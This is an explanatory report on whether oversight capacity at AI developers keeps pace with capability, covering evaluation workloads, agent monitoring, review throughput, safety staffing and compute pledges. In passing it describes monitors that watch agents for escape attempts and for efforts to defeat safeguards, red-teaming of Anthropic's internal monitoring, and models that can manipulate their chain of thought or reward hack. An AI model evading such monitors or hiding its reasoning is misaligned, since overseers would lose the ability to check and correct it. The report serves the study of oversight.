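# Why oversight capacity at AI developers may lag capability growth

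## What are oversight capacity and oversight demand?

Companies that build large AI models also have to oversee them, which means testing a model before release, monitoring it once people are using it, and deciding what to do when something looks wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have to decide in advance how much oversight to provide for, because reviewers take time to hire and train, and good tests take time to build. Meanwhile the models improve and people use them more, so a team sized for this year's models may be too small for next year's.

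Much of the strain comes from agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, running code and using other software with little human instruction. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time.

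### The work to be planned

Tests before release, usually called evaluations, measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model offered with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic tested, among other things, whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, how well it could attack computer systems, how it answered harmful requests, whether instructions hidden in a web page could hijack it, and whether it misled users. Some of the biology tests need people to run them, while others run automatically. Anthropic's staff ran most of the evaluations. Outside evaluators also assessed different versions of the model, and Anthropic used their findings in its launch decision.

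One of those outside evaluators is METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that the group had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The group used this access to assess the risk from agents working inside the four companies. Governments also test models, as Britain does through the UK AI Security Institute.

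In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developers find the faults first. Anthropic has its own Frontier Red Team and also engages crowd workers through data-work platforms for adversarial testing. Testers can also attack the oversight itself. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. This account comes from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's 186-page document.

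No set of tests covers everything an agent may do. People build agents to handle many uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Testing behaviour over many steps takes far more resources than testing single answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people must also supervise agents while they run.

Automated systems do most of that monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to larger automated investigators, which review the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI says monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much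 computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (an automatic filter) that the company uses in its test environments to block an attempted escape before it happens, end the task and alert a human.

People handle the last stage of oversight. At OpenAI, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and if those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. At Anthropic, researchers who specialise in keeping untrusted AI systems in check read about 50 agent records a week that automatic filters have picked out of internal traffic. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also lists employees' informal monitoring during daily use among the company's safeguards. A separate Safeguards Team handles oversight of customers. According to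 Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

### Demand, capacity and the gap between them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for how much oversight an AI company needs and how much it carries out. The paper covers the research process inside AI companies as AI systems take over parts of it. In its account, someone has oversight of that process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing an AI system's code for errors. Approving code without understanding it therefore hardly counts as oversight.

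Oversight demand is the amount of oversight a process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. The terms also apply to release tests and to monitoring customers' agents. Demand is then the testing, review and monitoring that a developer's models and agents need in a given period, and capacity is the staff, expertise, computing power and tools available to do it.

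It is tempting to read the gap as demand minus capacity. Chan and colleagues measure it against the oversight achieved, because an organisation may have capacity and leave it unused, whether to save money or through negligence. With D for demand, C for capacity and A for the oversight achieved, the gap splits into two parts:

D − A = (D − C) + (C − A)

Hiring reduces D − C. It does nothing by itself for C − A, the capacity that exists and goes unused.

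Anthropic's contractor platforms are an example of C − A. The company had classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons from May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where outside workers gave feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so no flags reached a reviewer, and adding reviewers would not have changed that.

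Outside testers add to oversight capacity only when a developer gives them access. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of the UK institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Automating research can widen the gap or narrow it, and Chan and colleagues list mechanisms for both. AI tools may free researchers to spend more time on review. Agents also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. But automated researchers produce more code and experiments to check, and a company that relies on them may employ fewer people who can check that work. Those who remain may lose their detailed knowledge of the code. Researchers may also spend the time they save on making models more capable, which raises oversight demand again.

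### The throughput condition

For the part of the work that people do, a simple inequality tells whether capacity is sufficient. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes it as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the hours a reviewer needs for one item at the required depth, and C is the reviewer hours available. The product V × L is the load. When it exceeds C, the coverage ratio C/(V × L) falls below one, and either some items go unread or each gets less attention.

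Suppose five reviewers each have 30 hours a week for flagged cases, so C is 150. If 200 cases arrive each week and each takes half an hour, the load is 100 hours and the team keeps up. If the number of cases doubles to 400, the load is 200 hours and coverage drops to 0.75, so the team either leaves 100 cases unread or cuts each review from 30 minutes to about 22. If the agents also take on longer tasks and each case needs 45 minutes, the load reaches 300 hours, triple the original load from twice as many cases.

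An overloaded team may not notice that it is missing violations. Suppose that one case in fifty is a real violation and that reviewers catch every violation they read. With 200 cases, the team finds all four. With 400 half-hour cases, it reads only 300, so on average it finds six violations and misses two. Its count of catches rises even though it now misses some. Naito argues that institutions respond to the errors they observe while undetected ones accumulate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and describes how people who face a constant stream of approval requests come to trust the output and approve by reflex. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect sheer volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot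 understand.

Naito wrote about patent offices, courts and peer review, and presented the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Evidence from patent examination gives it some support. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The analogy with AI developers is imperfect because a patent office cannot choose how many applications arrive, while a developer can limit how many agents its own staff run. An overload inside the company is therefore partly its own decision. Use by customers is closer to Naito's case.

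In monitoring, V at the human stage also depends on the filters applied before it. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests, and the first scan left 9.2 million for further review. Reviewing these at ten minutes each would have taken about 850 people a year. Anthropic had Claude review them. Sampling also reduces the load. One of Anthropic's internal monitors covers 25 per cent of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other tool-using API traffic. A developer can always make V × L fit C by tightening a filter or lowering a sampling rate, so a company may have a large oversight gap even if its review team has no backlog.

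### What a capacity plan contains

A capacity plan turns these quantities into decisions about hiring and buying. It starts with a forecast, which has to cover both the number of cases and the hours per case. The forecast is more useful as a range than as a single figure.

The plan also needs to include lead times, the time between deciding to add capacity and having it in use. These differ greatly between resources. Computing power can move within days. In the training workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to other models rose by 17.2 per cent in the week after the company restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026. Adding a specialist reviewer takes longer, because the developer has to find, hire and train one.

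Utilisation is the share of available capacity that is busy. Planners normally set a target well below 100 per cent because alerts come in bursts and waiting times climb steeply as a team approaches full use. If the five reviewers above aim for 80 per cent, they should plan on 120 hours of work a week and keep 30 hours above the forecast as reserve capacity to absorb surges and errors.

Finally, a developer needs a rule for when to add capacity. A sensible rule is to forecast the load one lead time ahead and start adding capacity when the forecast exceeds the target. If a new reviewer takes six months to bring in and the load grows by 5 per cent a month, the present load of 100 hours will be 134 by then, so the team should start hiring now, while a third of its hours are still free. The developer can also use a gating rule, under which training, internal use or release waits until specified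 oversight is in place, to limit the load if the added capacity comes late.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say oversight is falling behind may mean that capacity is low, that it grows more slowly than demand, or that planners keep erring in one direction. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

A claim that oversight capacity is low describes a single point in time. It requires a measure of the oversight available and a standard for how much is enough. The standard is harder to set because oversight costs money and can slow research, and people disagree about how much expense and delay to accept. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in demand rather than its absolute level. Whether a sampling rate of 0.2 per cent is too low depends on how much harm could pass through the unsampled traffic. A better test is to plant known violations and count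 how many reach a human reviewer, though a poor result may mean that the developer has capacity it isn't using.

A claim about growth needs two series over the same period, one for demand and one for capacity, in comparable units. In Naito's model, if load grows at an annual rate g and capacity at a rate h, load overtakes capacity only if g is greater than h, and it does so after

t = ln(s) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]

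years, where s is the ratio of capacity to load at the start and is above one. The five reviewers begin with s = 1.5. If their load doubles every year while capacity grows by 50 per cent, they run out after about 17 months, so slower growth is compatible with a comfortable position today. Figures on agent running time give only a rough indication of demand, since not every hour of agent work needs the same scrutiny. Headcount is an equally rough measure of capacity, because better tools may let each reviewer cover more.

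Testing the claim that planners err in one direction requires comparing forecasts recorded beforehand with what then happened. One underestimate may be bad luck, but a run of them with few overestimates points to bias. The evidence is stronger if the planners had seen their earlier errors and repeated them.

A lag is systematic if oversight capacity repeatedly falls short as demand grows, rather than once because of a bad forecast. Showing this requires measuring the oversight gap at several dates. Biased forecasts can cause such a lag, but so can slow hiring after an accurate forecast, or managers who foresaw the workload and declined to pay for enough reviewers. Planners who always underestimate demand may also never run short, if they keep enough spare capacity. Telling these cases apart requires the forecasts, hiring plans and budgets from before each shortfall, as well as a record of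 the shortfalls.

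## How does the need for oversight grow as models improve?

Oversight demand comes partly from testing models and partly from watching agents at work. Testing takes more hours when a developer has more versions of its models to test (N), more kinds of risk to cover (K) or more work in each test (H). For agents, the hours depend on how many tasks they carry out (W), what share of those tasks needs a person's review (p) and how long each review takes (L). Together,

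demand = N × K × H + W × p × L

The product W × p is the number of cases for review, which is V in Naito's inequality.

Suppose a developer tests four versions of a model in a year against five kinds of risk, at 100 hours a test, for a total of 2,000 hours. The next year it tests six versions against six kinds of risk, at 150 hours a test, for a total of 5,400 hours. The number of versions, the number of risks and the hours per test each grew by half or less, but the total is 2.7 times as large because they multiply. The work of reviewing agents compounds in the same way, as it did for the five reviewers whose load tripled when their cases doubled.

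Better models tend to change several of these drivers at once. People give a more capable agent more and longer tasks, which raises both W and L, and new abilities bring new risks to test for. But p may fall, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking. Whether demand for oversight rises overall depends on which effect is larger.

### More versions and more kinds of risk

Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that pace it would release about 30 a year, though seven weeks is too short to establish a growth rate. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, and by mid-November its researchers were describing how agents had helped with the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

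N is larger than the number of releases, because developers also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Since pausing training on its latest models in the summer of 2026, OpenAI has required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A developer that tests five checkpoints and the final model tests six versions per release.

Progress may also be speeding up. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that METR measured Anthropic's improvement on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this. Faster progress means more releases, larger steps between them, or both. Chan and colleagues point out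 that larger steps raise the stakes of each decision to build the next model, so a developer may want more evidence before each one.

The number of risks that oversight must cover tends to jump when a model crosses a threshold. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Preliminary evidence in August led OpenAI to move all work on the model into more secure research environments. A planner extrapolating from earlier models would have had little warning of the extra work. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects risks to spread to the physical world as models direct robots in warehouses, factories and laboratories.

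When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer also needs a different kind of test. While the model fails a test of a dangerous ability, the failure is evidence that it is safe to release. Once it passes, the developer has to show that the safeguards work against people trying to defeat them, which takes red-teamers far longer than running a fixed set of questions.

### What OpenAI has measured

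OpenAI's September 2026 report contains the most detailed public figures on agent activity inside a developer. It put agent activity in mid-August at 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) per human workday. By then the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, up from modest amounts in January. Researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 a day.

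These numbers soon went out of date. In October, median spending was $2,400 a day and running time averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, The Rundown AI reported from OpenAI's November update. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

Median spending therefore quadrupled in about two months. This is consistent with the *Data Insights* series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, which estimates that agent spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month. A year of monthly doubling would multiply spending by about 4,000, so the trend can't last, but planners can't tell from this when it will end.

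Running time grew more slowly than spending, by a factor of about 1.8 between mid-August and October if OpenAI measured it the same way in both reports. The gap may come partly from comparing a median with an average, and partly from agents using more computing power per hour. It still matters for planning, because scaling review with spending would provide more than twice as much review as scaling it with running time.

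### What running time reveals about review

Kahn described the 3.1 figure as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI measured time rather than output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day. That total includes the hours of agents that may run at the same time and of the subagents they start.

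Agents' running time is a fair guide to the cost of automated monitoring, because OpenAI's monitors examine every token and their cost grows roughly in step with what the agents produce. It is a much poorer guide to how much human review is needed. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds many hours but may leave almost nothing to check, while another might take under a minute to change a security setting that could warrant an hour of expert review. OpenAI also cautions that its figures miss some agent use and that "researcher" covers everyone in its research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff.

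OpenAI's data on interventions come closer to measuring the human work involved. Over the six months to July, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Kahn instead reported those hours as the time the agents took. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

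In most interventions of this kind, the researcher is probably redirecting an agent that is heading towards a useless result, not checking whether it exceeded its permissions. But a researcher who steps in still sees some of the agent's work, which gives the company some informal oversight. The company loses this oversight as agents need less help. Several OpenAI teams that hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Fewer colleagues now see those experiments in passing, so the company may need more formal review even as its agents seem to need less attention.

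An average intervention rate also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). If researchers shift their agents from the first kind of work to the second, the agents' work will need more review even if they run for the same amount of time.

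Reviewing a piece of work can take longer when other work depends on it. In October 2026 OpenAI published a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A reviewer who finds a mistake in an agent's code may likewise have to trace every later experiment that used the code.

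Reviews may also take longer because reviewers have less evidence of what a model was trying to do. They often look for this in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the chain of thought is "progressively diminishing", since advanced models can manipulate it and sometimes complete tasks with many steps without writing out any reasoning. Reviewers then have to infer the agent's purpose from its actions.

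### Growth in computing power

There is no public count of agent tasks, but available computing power limits how many can run. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

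Capacity to run agents is growing faster than that. According to an estimate Epoch AI published in November 2026, it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference comes from how well the chips handle agents' workloads. Spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

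Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the computing power built over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. They base this on projected shipments of memory chips, and slow data-centre construction could delay the growth. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Sevilla in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which is a reason to doubt that much of this capacity would sit idle. Most of the agents would work for customers, who would check much of the work themselves, but the developer would still have to watch for misuse.

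If agent activity grew in line with inference capacity, and the share needing review and the time per review stayed the same, a team of 20 reviewers would have to grow to 92 within a year. Automated monitoring would grow by the same factor, but at a fixed overhead of 20 per cent, its share of the computing budget would stay the same. Human review capacity does not grow automatically when a company buys more chips.

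### Why longer tasks cost more to test

To test whether an agent can do a week's work, a developer has to give it a task of that size. Someone must design the task, build the software environment for it and decide what counts as success. The agent then has to run for longer than it would on a smaller task, usually several times because its results vary, and a person may have to read a long record to find out why it failed.

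Comparing models with people adds a further cost, because testers have to pay skilled people to do each task to learn how long it takes them. The table assumes three people per task at $100 an hour. Its last two columns show the results if only 1,200 hours of skilled people's time are available. The standard error is the typical size of a chance error in the score, calculated here for a model that passes half of the tasks and attempts each one once.

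| Human time per task | Comparison runs for 50 tasks | Cost | Tasks covered by 1,200 hours | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 150 hours | $15,000 | 400 | 2.5 points |
| 8 hours | 1,200 hours | $120,000 | 50 | 7 points |
| 40 hours | 6,000 hours | $600,000 | 10 | 16 points |

A tester with a fixed budget can therefore learn less about a model's ability on long tasks, which is the ability a developer most needs to know about. The real cost is likely to be higher than the table shows, because people give up on long tasks or fail them. If only half succeed, three successful runs take about six attempts. Hiring more people also doesn't shorten a 40-hour task, because each person still needs a working week to do it.

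Chan and colleagues judge that randomised trials comparing people with AI systems on research work take significantly more effort than ordinary evaluations or staff surveys, and they suggest that companies start with the measures that take less effort. That is sensible advice for a company with no data, but surveys cannot show whether an agent can do a particular dangerous task.

Old, short tasks stop distinguishing between models as the models improve, although keeping them would save testers money. A model that passes every task in a set gets the same score whether it is slightly or vastly better than the set requires. In the logistic model that is standard in educational testing, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the chance of passing. This product is 0.25 when the model passes half the time and about 0.01 when it passes 99 per cent of the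 time. A tester would therefore need about 25 of the easy tasks to learn as much as from one task that the model passes half the time.

The length of the tasks that models can complete is growing quickly. When Chan and colleagues wrote their paper, early in 2026, the best model passed 80 per cent of the coding tasks that take experts an hour and ten minutes. By September, OpenAI described a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two measures are not directly comparable, but evaluators would clearly learn little about the later system from a test made up of one-hour tasks. Epoch AI and METR built a new benchmark of longer coding tasks, MirrorCode, announced in June in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

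### Could better models need less oversight?

There is a serious case that demand for oversight will fall, at least per unit of agent activity. Chan and colleagues note that more capable systems may make fewer errors than people do. They also list reasons AI systems might make more errors, such as poisoned training data and reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

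OpenAI's figures give the optimistic view some support. The Rundown AI reports that from March to October 2026, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The share in which agents failed or needed help therefore fell by about 30 per cent for the shorter tasks and 25 per cent for the longer ones. Part of the improvement may come from researchers giving agents more suitable tasks.

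But the total need for review falls only if the need per task drops faster than the number of tasks rises. A 30 per cent drop offsets 43 per cent growth in the number of tasks. At OpenAI, agents' running time rose by about 80 per cent in roughly two months, while the gain in reliability took seven months. Unless the extra running time went mostly into longer tasks, the number of tasks in which agents failed or needed help went up. If activity grew 4.6-fold a year, in line with inference capacity, the need for review per task would have to fall by 78 per cent a year to keep the total constant.

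Higher reliability also makes the remaining failures harder to find. A reviewer who reads 150 randomly chosen cases and finds no violations can be 95 per cent confident that they occur in fewer than about one case in 50. The reviewer would need about 1,500 clean cases to have the same confidence that violations occur in fewer than one in 500. Developers will want this stricter standard as agents take on work where a single failure could do great harm.

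Reusable tests are a stronger reason for optimism. Suppose a test takes 1,000 hours to build and 20 hours to run. If the developer uses it on four versions, the work averages 270 hours per version. Over twelve versions, the average falls to about 103. Frequent releases can therefore reduce the testing work per version, provided the new versions differ little from one another and the test can still tell them apart. If capability grows twice as fast, a test stays useful for about half as long, and the developer has to build replacements twice as often.

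Falling inference prices make it cheaper to rerun tests, but also to run more agents. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion agents worldwide if they run on cheap models.

Developers can also save work by using the same safeguards for several agents or models. If all agents run inside one locked-down environment, the security team can test that environment thoroughly once instead of examining each agent's access separately. A filter that works for several models saves work in the same way. The developer still has to test how each new model behaves inside the shared environment, since a more capable model may be able to escape where earlier ones could not. A mistake in a shared safeguard also does more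 damage, as when one wrong setting at Anthropic switched off blocking across its contractor platforms.

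## Have safety staff and budgets grown with capability?

If demand for oversight rises severalfold a year, a developer has to expand its safety staff and computing power quickly or get much more out of each person. None of the major developers appears to publish a yearly count of its safety staff or a safety budget. Most figures come from outsiders and describe a single date, so they don't show how fast staff or budgets have grown.

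Growth in capability is easier to document. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" here means that Claude did most of the work from high-level instructions while people supervised. Copies of Claude also did the grading, so the figures could be wrong, but only a very large error could account for the whole rise.

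METR based its estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed on about 11 weeks of internal company data and on staff interviews, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Outsiders can check little of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

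### Counting safety staff

The best-known headcount comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who called her figures a rough estimate. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (18 March 2026), she wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

The figures usually cited with the column come from secondary accounts. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. It puts OpenAI at about 200 and xAI at two or three, which would leave about 170 for the other two companies together. Mentat also warns that the counting method is undisclosed and that "safety" could mean alignment research, red-teaming, policing of users or policy work. The 3.4 per cent is therefore only a rough estimate. Even if the count missed half of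 the relevant people, the true share would be only about 7 per cent.

Olson's count also doesn't measure growth. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026), another secondary account, reports that news emerged shortly after the column appeared that OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year. If 200 of just over 4,000 employees worked on safety in March, their share was a little under 5 per cent. At 8,000 employees, OpenAI would need almost 400 safety staff to keep that share, and if it still had 200, the share would fall to 2.5 per cent. There seems to be no later count to show which is closer to what happened.

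The best public data on staff growth covers the whole field of AI safety. A September 2025 estimate put technical safety research at about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022, or 26 per cent growth a year. Non-technical work such as governance and advocacy rose from about 100 to 500. A curve fitted to the technical data back to 2010 gives slower growth of 21 per cent a year.

These growth rates are weak evidence about staffing at the developers. The estimate lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together they make up about one in seven of the people counted. The rest work at nonprofits, universities, start-ups and government institutes. The underlying dataset also has only one headcount per organisation, so the fitted curve appears to track the founding of new organisations and miss hiring within existing ones.

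Safety headcounts depend heavily on which jobs are included. The same estimate counts 15 people at OpenAI, while Olson's count six months later is about 200. OpenAI may have hired some safety staff in between, but the two counts almost certainly cover different jobs, so they are not evidence of thirteenfold growth.

In 2022 the same forecaster built a model that predicted 484 technical safety staff for 2025. The new count was 620, so the forecast was 22 per cent too low. Some of the difference may come from the new count's more complete list of organisations. Still, forecasters can underestimate the supply of safety work as well as the demand for it.

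### What a headcount leaves out

A count of safety staff is an imperfect measure of oversight capacity. A researcher who studies how models represent concepts internally may count as safety staff but never review an alert or test a release, while an engineer who builds permission controls for agents may do oversight work every day but be counted as product staff.

Reorganisations make safety staffing harder to measure. Suppose a developer has 100 people in safety teams and moves 40 of them into product teams, where they spend half their time on safety. The official safety headcount falls by 40 per cent, but the time spent on safety falls by only 20 per cent. A company can also rename an existing team and report growth without doing any more review. Moving safety staff into product teams may improve their work, because they see problems earlier, but it also puts them under managers whose main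 job is to ship the product.

Tools change how much each person can do. Anthropic had Claude review millions of transcripts, for example, and headcount figures don't include that work. But tools can also make a small team look adequate. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's researchers each week read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 agent records that automatic monitoring flags, or one in 2,000. If the number of flagged records rose tenfold and people still read 50, coverage would drop to one in 20,000 with no change in headcount.

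Companies could get a better measure from their own records of how much testing and review their staff complete. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs of what companies are investing in, such as whom they want to hire and what they publish.

### Job postings and publications

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed the open roles that leading developers advertised in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs made up 31 per cent of Anthropic's open roles, up from 17 per cent a year earlier, and 28 per cent of OpenAI's, up from 18 per cent. Research roles made up 12 per cent at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. The analysis has no separate figure for safety roles.

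OpenAI's 21 open roles in chip development made up 3 per cent of its listings, which implies about 700 listings in all. About 50 of those would be in research, with safety research as some part of the 50. But one listing may lead to ten hires or none, and some safety jobs, such as monitoring customers for misuse, would probably fall outside the research category.

The rise in sales hiring does not show that safety hiring fell. If a company advertises 100 jobs one year and 200 the next, safety can drop from 10 per cent of the listings to 7 and still grow from 10 jobs to 14. The postings are more informative about demand. A growing part of sales hiring is for engineers who help customers deploy AI. Their share of open roles rose from 5 to 11 per cent at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 per cent at OpenAI. If these engineers succeed, customers will run more agents, and the developer will have more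 use to monitor. A company that plans sales and safety hiring separately could create more work for its safety teams without hiring enough people to do it.

Publication data cover a longer period. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 research posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The estimated share of safety work rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

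The result for Anthropic surprised Finke, since the company has a reputation for putting safety first. But a commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its alignment posts on a separate website, which Finke's program had not searched, and Finke agreed that the analysis needed a second version. Another commenter noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main models, which lowers its safety share in the comparison.

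The more serious objection is that developers seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company runs 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects in a year, and publishes 50 of each. Safety then makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its research. If competition leads the company to publish only 25 capability projects the next year, the safety share of its publications rises to two thirds, even though its researchers have done the same work. Finke had expected developers to publish successful results after about six months, but the commenter replied that they rarely publish them at all.

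Even a perfect count of safety papers would be a weak measure of oversight capacity, because publishing a paper that may lead to better monitoring in a few years is different from testing a current model.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

A public commitment of resources should be easier to track than a headcount. The best-known one dates from July 2023, when OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years.

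People often shorten the pledge to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, which would have been a far larger commitment. If OpenAI had given the team 20 per cent of its mid-2023 capacity every year, and total capacity had tripled annually, the team's share would have fallen below 1 per cent by mid-2026. OpenAI's spending on computing has lately been rising at roughly that rate. A developer that wants safety research to keep pace with growth has to pledge a share of future computing power.

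OpenAI apparently did not deliver even the smaller amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team's computing budget never came close to 20 per cent and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

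*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had left by August 2024. AGI is AI that matches people at most kinds of work. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for such systems. In February 2026 it disbanded a small team responsible for explaining its mission to employees and the public. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs that month.

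These events do not show that OpenAI's total oversight capacity shrank. Some of the work moved to other teams, and Olson's count of about 200 safety staff, if roughly right, makes a collapse unlikely. The departures may still have weakened oversight more than staff counts show, because new hires need time to learn systems that their experienced colleagues knew well.

OpenAI had estimated in advance how much computing power the work should get and had publicly pledged that amount. If Fortune's sources were right, better forecasting would not have prevented the shortfall, because it arose afterwards, when the team competed with others for chips and lost.

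### Computing power and money at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 measurements include the clearest figure any developer has given for safety's share of its resources. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development went to safety research.

Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate. It leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power that runs the company's safety classifiers. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training a frontier model, so 6 per cent of the computing power may represent more than 6 per cent of the researchers' effort. But Anthropic itself chose the week and decided what counted as safety work. The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it and track such figures, which would make the figures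 more credible.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the computing power used for research done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing power that goes to research done by AI. The figure concerns safety only on the first reading, which would mean that safety gets twice its usual share where AI does the research.

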